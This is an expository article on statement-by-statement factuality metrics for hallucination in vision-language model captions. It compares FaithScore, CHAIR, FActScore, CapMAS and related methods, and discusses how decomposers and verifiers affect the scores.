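# Checking captions statement by statement: how it measures hallucination in vision-language models, and what it misses

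## What statement-by-statement checking measures

A caption describes an image or a video. Captioning programs used to write one sentence of about ten words. Modern vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, write whole paragraphs. These captions sometimes name an object that is not in the picture, miscount, get a color wrong, or report an action nobody performed. Researchers call such content hallucination. Statement-by-statement checking is one way to measure it. An evaluator, nearly always a program, splits the caption into small claims, checks each one against the image or video, and reports the share that are correct.

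*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the word hallucination broadly, for plausible content that contradicts either the input or established knowledge about the world. Caption metrics mostly use a narrower sense and check claims against the input alone. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early metric of this kind for images, counts a claim as a hallucination if the image contradicts it or does not show it. A caption that gives a dog's name may well be right, but it counts as an error if nothing in the photograph supports the name.

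*OmniHallu* (2026) uses the same two conditions and labels an output hallucinated if it contains even one such claim. This label is very coarse for long captions. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images and paid annotators to correct every visual error. The share of captions with at least one error was 26% for nature photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The 200 poster captions averaged 257 words and contained 576 wrong spots in total, or just under three each. An all-or-nothing test would fail 90% of these captions, even though most of their text is probably correct. Measuring the share of true claims can distinguish them from captions that are wrong throughout.

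### An invented clip and five captions

The following example is fictional. In a short video clip, a cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs with a whisk. An unused lemon lies on the counter. Five captions are meant to describe this cooking step:

| | Caption | What is wrong | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs with a whisk." | Nothing | None |
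| B | "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs with a fork." | There is no fork in the clip | Hallucination |
| C | "A cook pours eggs into a bowl of milk and stirs with a whisk." | The milk and the eggs have traded places | Role error |
| D | "A cook stirs with a whisk." | The pouring is missing, and with it the milk, the bowl and the eggs | Omission |
| E | "A lemon lies on a counter near a cook." | The lemon is there but plays no part in the step | Salience error |

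The term salience error comes from Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026), in *DualFact+*, a metric for instructional videos. They also apply it to swapped roles, since everything named in a swapped caption is visible. Separate names are useful because someone who follows C would pour the wrong thing, while E only gives the reader a detail about a lemon. A binding error is similar to a role error, but it assigns a true attribute to the wrong thing, such as describing the bowl as yellow when the lemon is.

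### The formula

An atomic statement is a smallest claim in a caption that can be true or false by itself. (Papers also say atomic fact or atomic proposition.) Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, give the example "A house has a red roof and a chimney," which splits into "A house has a red roof" and "A house has a chimney." Once each statement has a verdict, the rest is a division. With $T$ true statements and $F$ false ones,

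$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{all statements}} = \frac{T}{T+F}.$$

Jing and colleagues illustrate statement-by-statement checking with a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a car. One model's answer yields five statements: there is a man, there are clothes, there is a car, the man is ironing, and he is standing on the back of the car. All five are true, so the score is 100%. A second model's answer is the same except that it puts him on the front of the car, so four of the five statements are true and the score is 80%. A reader can trace the missing 20% to the false statement in the list.

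Coverage, also called recall, is the share of what a caption should describe that it does describe. It is harder to compute than precision, whose denominator comes from the caption itself, because someone has to decide what belongs on a list of everything worth saying about the picture.

### Why older scores could not do the job

The standard way to grade a caption used to be to compare it with reference captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU counts how many of the caption's short word sequences also occur in the references. METEOR and ROUGE put more weight on how much of the reference the caption recovers. CIDEr gives informative words more weight than common ones, and SPICE turns both texts into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, then compares them. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) point out in their survey, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal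 LLMs*, that none of these five metrics uses the image.

As a result, a false word lowers a caption's score only slightly. If caption A were the reference for the cooking clip, caption B would match it in thirteen of fourteen words. Caption C uses the same words as A in a different order, so any score based on matching single words is the same for both.

The same thing happens with real captions. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One model's caption, which had her sitting on a bench that was not there, got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while another model's caption without the bench got 0.54. The caption with the bench also scored higher on SPICE, but the correct one scored slightly higher on METEOR. They explain that a caption with enough right words can score high whatever else it contains.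 Training a model to maximize CIDEr can even increase hallucination. For one model they tested, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Caption length causes a separate problem. Sarto and colleagues scored the model LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with short human captions. When they asked for a brief description, its captions averaged about 15 words and its CIDEr score was 69.6. When they let it write freely, the captions averaged about 50 words and the score fell to 0.3. The score fell because the captions no longer resembled the references, not because the model had become worse at recognizing what was in the photographs. Researchers could in principle collect more and longer references, but Lee and colleagues consider the number needed for detailed captions impractical.

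Even with long references, word overlap does not show whether a caption is true. Lee and colleagues took detailed human-written captions and introduced controlled errors, such as moving a feather from above a cat to below it. The captions with falsified relations averaged 6.7 on CIDEr, higher than the 6.4 for the correct originals.

What about asking a language model for one overall grade? CLAIR does this: it has a language model rate a caption against reference captions. In the same test it did lower its grade for every kind of damage, from 86.9 for the originals to 85.2 for an added object, 83.5 for a changed relation and 80.0 for changed attributes. So the approach is not blind to errors. The objection Lee and colleagues raise is that the language model applies criteria of its own, which nobody has spelled out, and truth is only one of them. A grade of 80 could belong to a rich caption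 with a mistake in it or to a correct caption that is rather thin, and the number alone does not distinguish them. (There is also a family of metrics that compute a numerical similarity between picture and text with no splitting into statements, among them CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021.)

### From counting objects to counting facts

The first widely used measure of hallucination in captions is simpler than any of this. Rohrbach and colleagues called it CHAIR, and it counts objects:

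$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

A script looks in the caption for names of 80 kinds of object from the COCO collection, using a list of synonyms so that "player," for example, counts as a person. It then checks each object against the labels annotators gave to objects in the image and the captions people wrote for it. The caption about the woman on the bench mentions three objects (person, phone, bench), one of them invented, so it scores 0.33, where lower is better. One minus the score is the caption's factual precision when the only statements counted are ones like "there is a bench."

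That restriction is the main weakness, because it leaves out colors, counts, actions and relations, as well as any object not on the list. Every object in caption C is in the clip, so an object counter finds no errors, however long its list. Sarto and colleagues describe a successor, ALOHa, that uses a language model instead of a fixed list to pick out objects, but it still checks only objects.

CHAIR is still in use, but its word matching no longer works well. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) found that the script counts the color "orange" as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a claim that there is a dog. Of the 440 hallucinations it reported for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 (29%) were miscounts of these kinds, which is enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

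The move from objects to statements came from work on plain text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a model-written biography is true. A sentence was too large a unit for this, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some earlier work had required every piece to be right, which would give a zero to both biographies in the paper's illustration, although one has 66.7% of its facts right and the other 10.0%. Other work had added a label for partial support, but people tend to disagree about when it applies.

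So they split each biography into atomic facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of facts in a response $y$, its score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. With human checkers and a sample of 183 people as subjects, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the procedure is not. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and Min and colleagues therefore also built an automatic version, in which one language model does the splitting and another does the checking.

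The formula rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact has equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Statement-by-statement checking assumes that each statement is clearly true or false and that all statements matter equally. Captions don't fully fit these assumptions. If a video frame is blurred, people can disagree about whether the cook is holding a whisk. Equal weighting is probably the more serious problem, because "there is a lemon" counts as much as "the cook pours milk."

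FaithScore, by Jing and colleagues, applies the same method to images. It first sets aside sentences that do not describe the image, then splits the rest into atomic facts and calculates the share that are supported, checking them against the image instead of Wikipedia. An evaluator therefore needs no reference caption, and the facts can be about colors, counts and relations as well as objects.

### True, as opposed to complete or useful

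Factual precision measures whether what a caption says is true. Min and colleagues point out that it leaves out recall, so a model that often declines to answer, or that writes fewer facts, may score higher. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without mentioning how she got it back. Jing and colleagues give the same warning for images and suggest reporting the average length of the answers next to the score.

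There is still a decent case for measuring correctness separately. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a film-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. They also cite a study of visually impaired people who rely on automatic captions, some of whom wanted coverage while others wanted correctness. An invented object is a problem for the second group, and a single score combining coverage and correctness would serve neither group well.

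The score can mislead people who read it as a judgment of the whole caption. A checker can miss a role error in a caption like C because most of the caption is true (there is a cook, there are eggs, there is milk) and only one relation is wrong. Even a perfect checker would not catch omissions or irrelevant mentions, because nothing in D or E is false. Yet a reader would learn very little from D about what the cook did, and nothing from E.

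## Splitting a caption into statements

The denominator of factual precision is the number of statements in a caption, so a language model, called the decomposer, first has to list them. The decomposer normally works from the text alone, and a second model later compares the statements with the picture.

For caption A, "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs with a whisk," a reasonable list has seven entries:

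1. There is a cook.
2. There is milk.
3. There is a bowl.
4. There are eggs.
5. There is a whisk.
6. The cook pours the milk into the eggs.
7. The cook stirs with the whisk.

All seven are true, so A scores 100%. Caption B has a fork in place of the whisk. This one error makes both the fifth and seventh statements false, because the fork is listed both as an object and as the thing the cook stirs with. B therefore scores 5/7, or 71%. Another decomposer could split the same sentence into more or fewer statements, which would change B's score.

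### Separating description from opinion

Some of what a model writes about a picture doesn't describe it. In the ironing example, the user asked what was unusual about the photograph, and the model explained that people normally iron indoors. The photograph can't show whether that is true. A verifier that has to answer yes or no may well answer no, and the model then loses points for reasoning the user asked for.

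For FaithScore, Jing and colleagues therefore added a filter before the decomposer. The program splits an answer into clauses at punctuation marks, and ChatGPT, given a few worked examples, labels each clause as descriptive or analytical. Only descriptive clauses go to the decomposer. In 180 answers annotated by people, nearly half of the clauses were analytical. The share was small for questions requesting a detailed description and large for those requiring reasoning, so the filter matters much less for plain captions than for open-ended answers.

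To test the filter, three annotators labeled 1,382 clauses, and their majority label was treated as correct. ChatGPT matched it 90.74% of the time and LLaMA-7B, a small open model, 69.75%. Showing LLaMA-7B the surrounding text made no difference overall (69.68%). About 70% is a poor result, since labeling every clause descriptive would have been right a little over half of the time. Answers averaged 7.68 clauses, so ChatGPT mislabeled about 0.7 clauses per answer and LLaMA-7B about 2.3.

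A single mislabeled clause can change a short caption's score a lot. Suppose caption B had a comma and read "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs, stirring with a fork." If the filter drops the second clause as analytical, the five remaining statements are all true and the score rises from 71% to 100%. If it drops the first clause instead, only the two statements about the fork remain and the score is 0%. The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep an analytical clause. If caption A ended with "which will make the omelet fluffier" and the verifier rejected that claim, A would score 7/8, or 88%, even though it contains no visual error. An accuracy of 90.74% combines both kinds of mistake, so it does not show which is more common.

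Other metrics handle opinion differently. *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a metric for video with the same first author as FaithScore, has no separate filter and instead instructs the decomposer to leave out anything that is not descriptive. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training captioning models, uses a prompt that instructs the model to extract every assertion, including subjective ones and commentary. An assertion passes only if it is true and a person could point to the thing in the image, so opinions count against the caption. That seems fair if the user asked only for a description, but it would penalize a good answer to "What is unusual about this image?"

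Some evidence favors filtering before splitting, as FaithScore does. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tests how well language models pick out the claims that need checking. In one setup, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on claims that need checking and on claims that do not) was 78.0% for whole sentences and 68.2% for atomic facts. A short statement probably gives the model too little context to tell an observation from an inference.

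### From clauses to statements

In FaithScore's second step, ChatGPT turns the descriptive clauses into atomic facts of five categories: entity ("there is a bowl"), relation ("the cook pours the milk into the eggs"), color, count, and other. Jing and colleagues counted an average of 11.3 atomic facts per answer in their human evaluation, while CHAIR, which looks only for objects, found an average of 2.4.

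FIFA's categories are entities, attributes, relations and scenes. Relations include order in time, such as putting on a coat before leaving the house, which a metric for single images has no need of. Scene facts cover lighting and composition, but also atmosphere, with "the atmosphere looks happy" as an example. That is hard to square with the instruction to leave out non-descriptive content. (FIFA also adds event-level facts, which join related statements back together, as a safeguard against errors about who did what.)

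Lee and colleagues split captions without using a filter or categories. Their system, CapMAS, splits a caption, checks the pieces and rewrites the caption without the false ones. Their factuality score relies on the same kind of splitting. In a short prompt, they tell the decomposer that "All parts of the caption must be broken down into propositions" and give one example, in which "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three sentences. They accept the output even when a piece is not strictly atomic.

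The example caption about a house with a red roof and a chimney could be split into more than two statements. One of the two, "A house has a red roof," combines the claims that there is a house, that it has a roof and that the roof is red. A decomposer that followed FaithScore's categories could split the whole caption into six statements: there is a house, there is a roof, there is a chimney, the house has the roof, the house has the chimney, and the roof is red. If the roof is actually brown, the caption scores 50% with two statements and 83% with six.

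Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, ran CapMAS on 400 images. The captions averaged 186 words and split into an average of 29.3 statements, or about one for every six words. They also used a much coarser prompt to reward one of the captioning models during training. This prompt limits each statement to 12 words and the list to roughly 5 to 15 statements. It leaves out vague or subjective claims and keeps linked facts together, so "red car on the left" remains one statement. A 186-word caption would therefore yield about half as many statements under this prompt as under CapMAS's.

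### One caption, several scores

Caption B shows what the choice does to the score. The table gives three ways of splitting it, all of them accurate.

| Split | Statements (false ones in italics) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs. *The cook stirs with a fork.* | 1/2 = 50% |
| Seven statements | There is a cook. There is milk. There is a bowl. There are eggs. *There is a fork.* The cook pours the milk into the eggs. *The cook stirs with the fork.* | 5/7 = 71% |
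| Fine | There is a cook. There is milk. There is a bowl. There are eggs. *There is a fork.* The eggs are in the bowl. The cook pours the milk. The milk goes into the bowl. The cook stirs. *The cook stirs with the fork.* | 8/10 = 80% |

Finer splitting helps B because the extra statements are all about things the caption got right, but it would hurt if B said "a small silver fork." A fine split would then add "the fork is small" and "the fork is silver," both false because there is no fork.

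Using the same decomposer for every caption does not fully solve the problem, because which of two captions scores higher can depend on the decomposer. A variant of B with the same invented fork reads, "A cook pours milk into a bowl of eggs and stirs. A small silver fork lies nearby." A coarse split gives the variant three statements, two of them true, so it scores 67% to B's 50%. A fine split gives it twelve statements, eight of them true, so it still scores 67%, but B scores 80%.

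The effect also occurs with real model output. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, used the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore, for which 12 language models each wrote about 500 people. They split the unchanged texts with six different decomposers and found that the FActScore varied with the decomposer.

To compare the decomposers themselves, they defined a measure called DecompScore, the average number of statements per biography that the original sentences support:

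$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\{\, s \in D(y_i) : \text{the source sentence supports } s \,\}\right|,$$

where $D(y_i)$ is the list of statements that the decomposer writes for biography $y_i$ and $N$ is the number of biographies. The lowest value was 20.0, for a prompt taken from WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia. FActScore's own prompt got about 32. Their new method got 42.3, more than twice as many as the WiCE prompt from the same text. It relies on worked examples that they split by hand, so that each statement gives either a property of one thing or a relation between two. It also produced a lower FActScore than most of the other methods, so in these biographies the finest split made the models look less accurate, the reverse of what happens with caption B.

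The worked examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two of the prompts, with different instructions but the same examples, both scored around 32 and produced identical lists for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The number of examples made little difference. With a single fixed example in the FActScore prompt, the lists grew by 1.3 statements on average and FActScore moved by 0.06%. The effect apparently comes from how finely the examples split their sentences. Anyone comparing a new score with a published one therefore needs the original prompt, including its examples.

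Another choice is whether to list objects separately. Wanner and colleagues do not treat existence as a property, so their worked examples have no statements like "there is a bowl." FaithScore has a category for them. Caption C, in which the cook pours eggs into milk, has five existence statements that are all true, a false statement about the pouring and a true one about the stirring, so it scores 6/7, or 86%. Without the existence statements, it scores 1/2. Listing every object separately therefore raises the scores of captions that name the right objects but get their relations wrong.

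Wanner and colleagues argue that the best estimate of a text's true factual precision comes from the best decomposition, meaning the list that covers everything, adds nothing and splits the text as far as possible. This standard works for spotting bad decomposers. But DecompScore rewards longer lists, so a decomposer that repeated itself would score well. This is one reason to read the lists as well as count their statements, as Wanner and colleagues did for two sentences. It is also doubtful that caption B has one true precision, because whether its one wrong word amounts to a half, two sevenths or a fifth of the caption depends on a convention about how to count.

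### How fine to split

Very coarse and very fine splits both cause problems for the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in checking text claims, in which the decomposer did not split a statement with several parts and the verifier then accepted it on evidence for only some of them. The same could easily happen if caption B were checked as a single statement, since nearly all of it is true.

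Over-splitting leaves pieces that are too vague to check. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this problem in a scheme that cuts every claim into six fixed slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. Short claims don't have enough content to fill all six. Caption D, "A cook stirs with a whisk," has nothing for "when" or "why." A decomposer that writes only as many statements as the claim contains avoids this problem.

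Between these extremes, the best level seems to depend on the verifier. *CREDENCE* (2026) summarizes two attempts to match the splitting to the verifier. DyDecomp (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the level of splitting at which a given verifier is most confident, and the best level differed between verifiers. DAD (2026) trains the decomposer on feedback from the verifier, which improved fact-checking by up to 6.24 points of macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight). In a caption metric, however, tuning the split to a verifier changes the number of statements and therefore the score, so results from before and after the tuning are no longer comparable.

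Splitting does not always help. In *DecMetrics* (2025), fact-checking performance fell slightly when systems checked atomic facts and accepted a claim only if every fact had support. The paper attributes this to inessential facts that were hard to verify, since a single unsupported fact was enough to reject a claim. Caption metrics take an average, so the same fact would lower the score only by its share. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports large gains from splitting when each part of a claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label. When the evidence covered only the claim as a whole, or the labels were noisy, the gains shrank and sometimes turned into losses. A caption verifier usually gets the whole image for every statement, so the same problem might arise with small details in crowded scenes, though these experiments did not test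 captions.

### How often decomposers make mistakes

So far the lists have all been accurate. A decomposer can also invent a statement, leave one out or change its meaning.

The best results come from DualFact, the metric for instructional videos. Oguz and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B extract facts from captions and compared them with the annotators' own using F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model extracted. F1 ranged from 96.48% for objects in furniture-making videos to 100% for "with" relations, such as stirring with a spoon, in cooking videos. When they replaced the extracted facts with the annotators' facts, the final scores changed by less than 0.8 points on average for roles (action, ingredient, tool, location) and less than 1.2 points for relations between an action and its object, tool or place.

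These captions were among the easiest to split because annotators had already cut them down to one action each and filled in missing details, so that "Stir it" became "Stir the soup with a spoon in the pot." The extractor only had to sort the words into a few slots. Its F1 of 98% on these recipe steps is therefore little evidence of how well it would split a 186-word description of a living room.

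Results on freer text are a bit lower. For FIFA, Jing and colleagues had annotators list the facts in model-written answers about videos, then compared these lists with the automatic questions, one per fact. Of the automatic questions, 95.11% matched a fact on the annotators' lists, and 95.22% of the annotators' facts had a matching question. The decomposer therefore wrongly adds about one statement in twenty and misses about one in twenty. In a check of 100 samples for FaithScore, ChatGPT had made up 2% of the facts.

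*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments that found problems in 11 (9%): five slight changes of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved pronouns and one uninformative claim. The review found no invented or missing statements. Correcting the lists of statements changed scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and 0.006 across all 120.

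Bad splits probably affect FaithScore less than one result suggests. When Jing and colleagues ran FaithScore on facts that annotators had corrected, its correlation with human ratings (Pearson's r, times 100) rose from 48.2 to 58.5 with their best verifier, but only from 31.9 to 32.3 with the weakest of the three verifiers in this comparison. Some of the ten-point gain probably arises because the human ratings were themselves calculated from the share of false facts on the corrected lists. Those lists also reflect the annotators' decisions about which clauses were descriptive, so the filter accounts for part of the difference.

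These accuracy figures are consistent with the finding that scores depend heavily on the decomposer, because accuracy tests compare a list with a correct list made by the same rules. All three splits of caption B in the table would pass such a test, yet they give scores of 50%, 71% and 80%. DualFact's small shifts of 0.8 and 1.2 points show that its extractor follows DualFact's rules well, but not how much the score would change under other rules.

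To catch outright mistakes, Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every statement against the sentence it came from and discarding those the sentence does not support. This removed 1.2 of 43.5 statements per biography with their own method. It removed about 4 per biography with a method based on grammatical parsing, which had produced statements like "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." FActScore then rose in most cases, because the discarded statements were usually unsupported by Wikipedia as well. The check requires one more model call per statement and cannot recover anything the decomposer left out.

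### Pronouns, hedges, negation and counts

A verifier usually receives each statement without the rest of the caption, so a pronoun can make a statement impossible to check. The example in the CapMAS prompt, "He is tall," can be checked against a picture of one man but not against a picture of three. The extractor in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), which splits human-written reference captions into checklists, has an explicit rule to replace pronouns with nouns. However, the replacement can be wrong. An example in FaithScore's annotation interface reads "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp, with the skateboarder standing on it." The list of facts has the skateboarder standing on the skateboard, but "it" could also be the ramp, and a decomposer given only the text can't determine which is meant. DualFact's annotators settled such cases by looking at the video, and named an object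 only if it was visible and the interaction was unambiguous.

Hedges are harder, because there are at least three defensible ways to treat them. Given one of FaithScore's examples, "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan," a decomposer can drop the hedged clause, test the plain claim that the bird is a swan, or keep the hedge and test whether the bird is likely a swan. FaithScore's example labels mark the clause as analytical, so the filter drops it, and a model that mistakes a goose for a swan is not penalized if it says "likely." A captioning model could exploit this, because an invented fork would not lower the score if the filter treats "stirring with what is likely a fork" the same way. Testing the plain claim prevents this but treats a cautious model and an overconfident one the same. The decomposition prompt in *The Warrant Gap* requires every qualifier to appear in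 some statement, which is the most faithful to the text, but "appears to be a fork" is very hard to prove false when the object is a whisk seen from a bad angle.

CapMAS sends hedged claims to the verifier too, and the results are inconsistent. Jain and colleagues describe a mountain scene that a CapMAS caption called "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot." They regard this claim as plausible but unverifiable. The caption's precision was 85.2%, against 96.3% for the plain model's caption. Another model's caption said that the tone of a wooden sign in a photograph suggested a humorous or ironic message, and that caption scored 100%.

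If a decomposer drops a "no", it reverses the meaning of the statement, much as CHAIR's word matching counted "no dog" as a mention of a dog. FIFA deals with this by defining entity facts as the presence or absence of an object. Negative statements also make it easy to raise a score, since almost anything is absent from a given picture. If caption B added that there is no dog, no cat and no child in the kitchen, its score would rise from 5/7 to 8/10. A strict reading of BalCapRL's rule would prevent this, because an absent object can't be pointed to in the picture, but it would also reject useful statements such as "there is no handrail on the stairs."

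Methods differ on whether to treat a number as a separate statement. For FaithScore, ChatGPT split "The two suitcases in the image are black" into three facts: there are two suitcases, the suitcases are black, and there are two suitcases again. According to Jing and colleagues, an annotator should delete the repeated fact and add "There are suitcases." If the picture shows three black suitcases, the corrected list scores 2/3, because only the number is wrong. ChatGPT's list scores 1/3, because it counts the wrong number twice and has no separate statement that there are suitcases. DualFact doesn't record quantities, so it doesn't penalize a caption that says four eggs when the cook used three. The checklists in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* give counts, colors and materials twice the weight of objects.

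## Checking each statement against the image or video

A verifier receives a statement and the image or video, and returns a verdict. For caption B, a perfect verifier would reject "There is a fork" and "The cook stirs with the fork" and accept the other five statements. Real verifiers sometimes reject true statements or accept false ones. Designs differ in how they phrase the question and what evidence they give the verifier.

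### Kinds of verifier

FaithScore treats the check as visual entailment, meaning that a model decides whether the image gives enough evidence that a statement is true. A statement therefore fails if the image contradicts it or doesn't show whether it is true.

Jing and colleagues tested seven candidate verifiers on 1,380 facts labeled by three annotators:

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.07% |
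| mPLUG | 84.35% |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 82.83% |
| OFA | 82.39% |
| OFA-EM | 79.42% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 77.97% |
| LLaVA | 67.17% |

These models are years out of date, and even at the time their figures were less impressive than they look. The facts came from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which had FaithScores of 0.84 and 0.81 on similar questions. If the labeled facts were true about that often, a verifier that accepted every fact would have been right about 82% of the time. That is higher than three of the seven candidates scored and only three points below the best.

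LLaVA-1.5, the winner, is a general vision-language model, and the later metrics also use models of this type. These are the same kind of model that produces the hallucinations, but Jing and colleagues argue that a verifier only has to give a short answer, and short answers tend to contain fewer hallucinations. In their data, InstructBLIP's FaithScore fell from 0.895 for answers that named one object to 0.662 for answers that named ten. This is decent evidence that long answers go wrong more often, but it doesn't show that one-word answers are reliable, and LLaVA's 67% suggests that they sometimes weren't.

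The wording of the question can also affect the answer. When correcting captions, CapMAS puts only "True or False?" before the statement. For a training reward, Jain and colleagues used a stricter prompt that tells the model to answer FALSE if the claim is wrong, hallucinated or not visible, and not to use outside knowledge. Given "The cook is making an omelet," a model with the short prompt might well answer "True," since milk and eggs are often used to make omelets. With the stricter prompt, it should answer "False," because the clip ends before anyone cooks anything.

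For video, FIFA (Jing and colleagues, 2025) has a language model turn each fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a bowl?", which a video question-answering model then answers. The rewriting is about 99% accurate, but the answering is much less so. On 1,269 questions with human labels, the best of six models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was right 80.06% of the time. Video-LLaMA3, with about a tenth as many parameters, reached 79.51%, and the weakest model reached 71.56%.

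For DualFact, Oguz and colleagues trained their own verifier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on video clips paired with true and false statements. A language model wrote the false statements by changing a detail in a true one, such as by replacing the correct tool with a plausible alternative.

The CapMAS factuality score, which is separate from the part that corrects captions, gives the verifier, GPT-4o, a reference caption written by a person as well as the image. The reference can settle details that the model can't make out, such as whether a blurred utensil is a whisk or a fork. But someone has to write a detailed caption for every image.

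A reference caption alone would be poor evidence, because no caption mentions everything. In DualFact's user study, people judged facts extracted from captions, once against the video and once against the reference caption. They accepted 84.30% of the facts about roles, such as the tool or the location, when using the video, but only 45.66% when using the caption. For relations, the figures were 60.34% and 21.55%. A judge with both sources should avoid most of these false rejections, provided it does not treat a fact's absence from the reference as evidence against it.

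### From a probability to a verdict

A model that answers "True" may be nearly certain or almost undecided. The CapMAS correction step uses this information by reading the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word. For a statement $u$, the hallucination score is

$$H(u) = -\log\big(\max(p(\text{True}) - p(\text{False}),\ \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined when "False" is the likelier answer. A high score means that the statement is probably a hallucination.

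Lee and colleagues printed the equation with "min" instead of "max," which must be a misprint. The minimum can never exceed $\epsilon$, so even a statement with a 99% probability of being true would get a very high hallucination score. Jain and colleagues, who reran the pipeline in 2026, give the formula with "max."

CapMAS accepts a statement if $H(u)$ is at most a threshold $\pi$. If the probabilities of "True" and "False" add up to 1, a threshold of 1.0 requires a probability of at least 68% for "True." A threshold of 0.5 requires 80%, and 0.3 requires 87%. Suppose the statement "The cook stirs with the whisk" is true, and the verifier gives "True" a probability of 75%. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.5 and the score is 0.69, so the statement passes at a threshold of 1.0 but fails at 0.5.

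Lee and colleagues chose the threshold using five example images and also reported results for other values. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B as both captioner and verifier, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the factual precision of the corrected captions from 72.2% to 76.9%. Coverage fell from 46.9% to 43.7% because the stricter verifier also removed true statements. Lowering the threshold further, to 0.3, reduced coverage to 40.0% but left precision almost unchanged at 76.8%, so the additional statements it removed were apparently true about as often as the ones it kept.

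### Why check statements one at a time?

Splitting a caption is only worth the trouble if a model judges the pieces better than it could judge them in place. Lee and colleagues tested this on objects. They had LLaVA-NeXT write very detailed descriptions of images, used GPT-4 to list the objects mentioned, and had people label each object as real or hallucinated. They then compared four ways of telling the two apart:

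| Method | How it scores an object | AUROC | Real objects flagged when catching 95% of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Asks LLaVA-NeXT whether the object is in the photo, without showing it the caption | 81.4 | 71.7% |
| Consistency | Counts how many of 40 newly generated captions mention the object | 73.5 | 75.6% |
| Object detector | Looks for the object with a separate detection model | 61.5 | 95.7% |
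| Confidence | Uses the probability LLaVA-NeXT gave the word while writing the caption | 57.5 | 95.1% |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a method rates a randomly chosen hallucinated object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect method gives 100.

A model's confidence in its own words detects hallucinations little better than guessing. Lee and colleagues propose that as a model writes a long caption, it relies increasingly on the text it has already written and less on the image. A word's probability then mostly reflects how well it fits the text. After "a bowl of eggs and," the word "fork" is likely whether or not the picture shows one.

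Consistency has a similar weakness, because each of the 40 new captions can invent the same plausible object. If 30 of the 40 captions of the cooking clip mentioned a fork and only 8 mentioned the lemon, this method would rate the invented fork as more trustworthy than the real lemon. Neither confidence nor consistency caught hallucinations after about the 192nd token (a token is a word or part of a word), as one would expect if the image's influence fades as the caption grows.

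The experiment supports separate checking, but it is fairly narrow. It used one captioning model and tested only whether objects exist, so it provides little evidence about actions or relations. Isolation also differs from the other methods in two ways: it removes the caption and asks a direct question. Asking the same question with the caption still in view would have shown how much of the gain comes from removing the caption. Isolation was the best of the four methods, but all four were weak. At a setting that caught 95% of the hallucinated objects, isolation also flagged 71.7% of the real ones.

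Some metrics judge the statements together. In the judging prompt that Jain and colleagues print for the CapMAS factuality score, GPT-4o gets the whole numbered list of statements and must return a list of verdicts. The model therefore sees "There is a fork" next to "The cook stirs with the fork," which restores some of the context that splitting removed.

### What an imperfect verifier does to the score

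Let $p$ be a caption's true factual precision, $s$ the share of true statements that the verifier accepts, and $c$ the share of false statements that it catches. The expected score is

$$\text{measured precision} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

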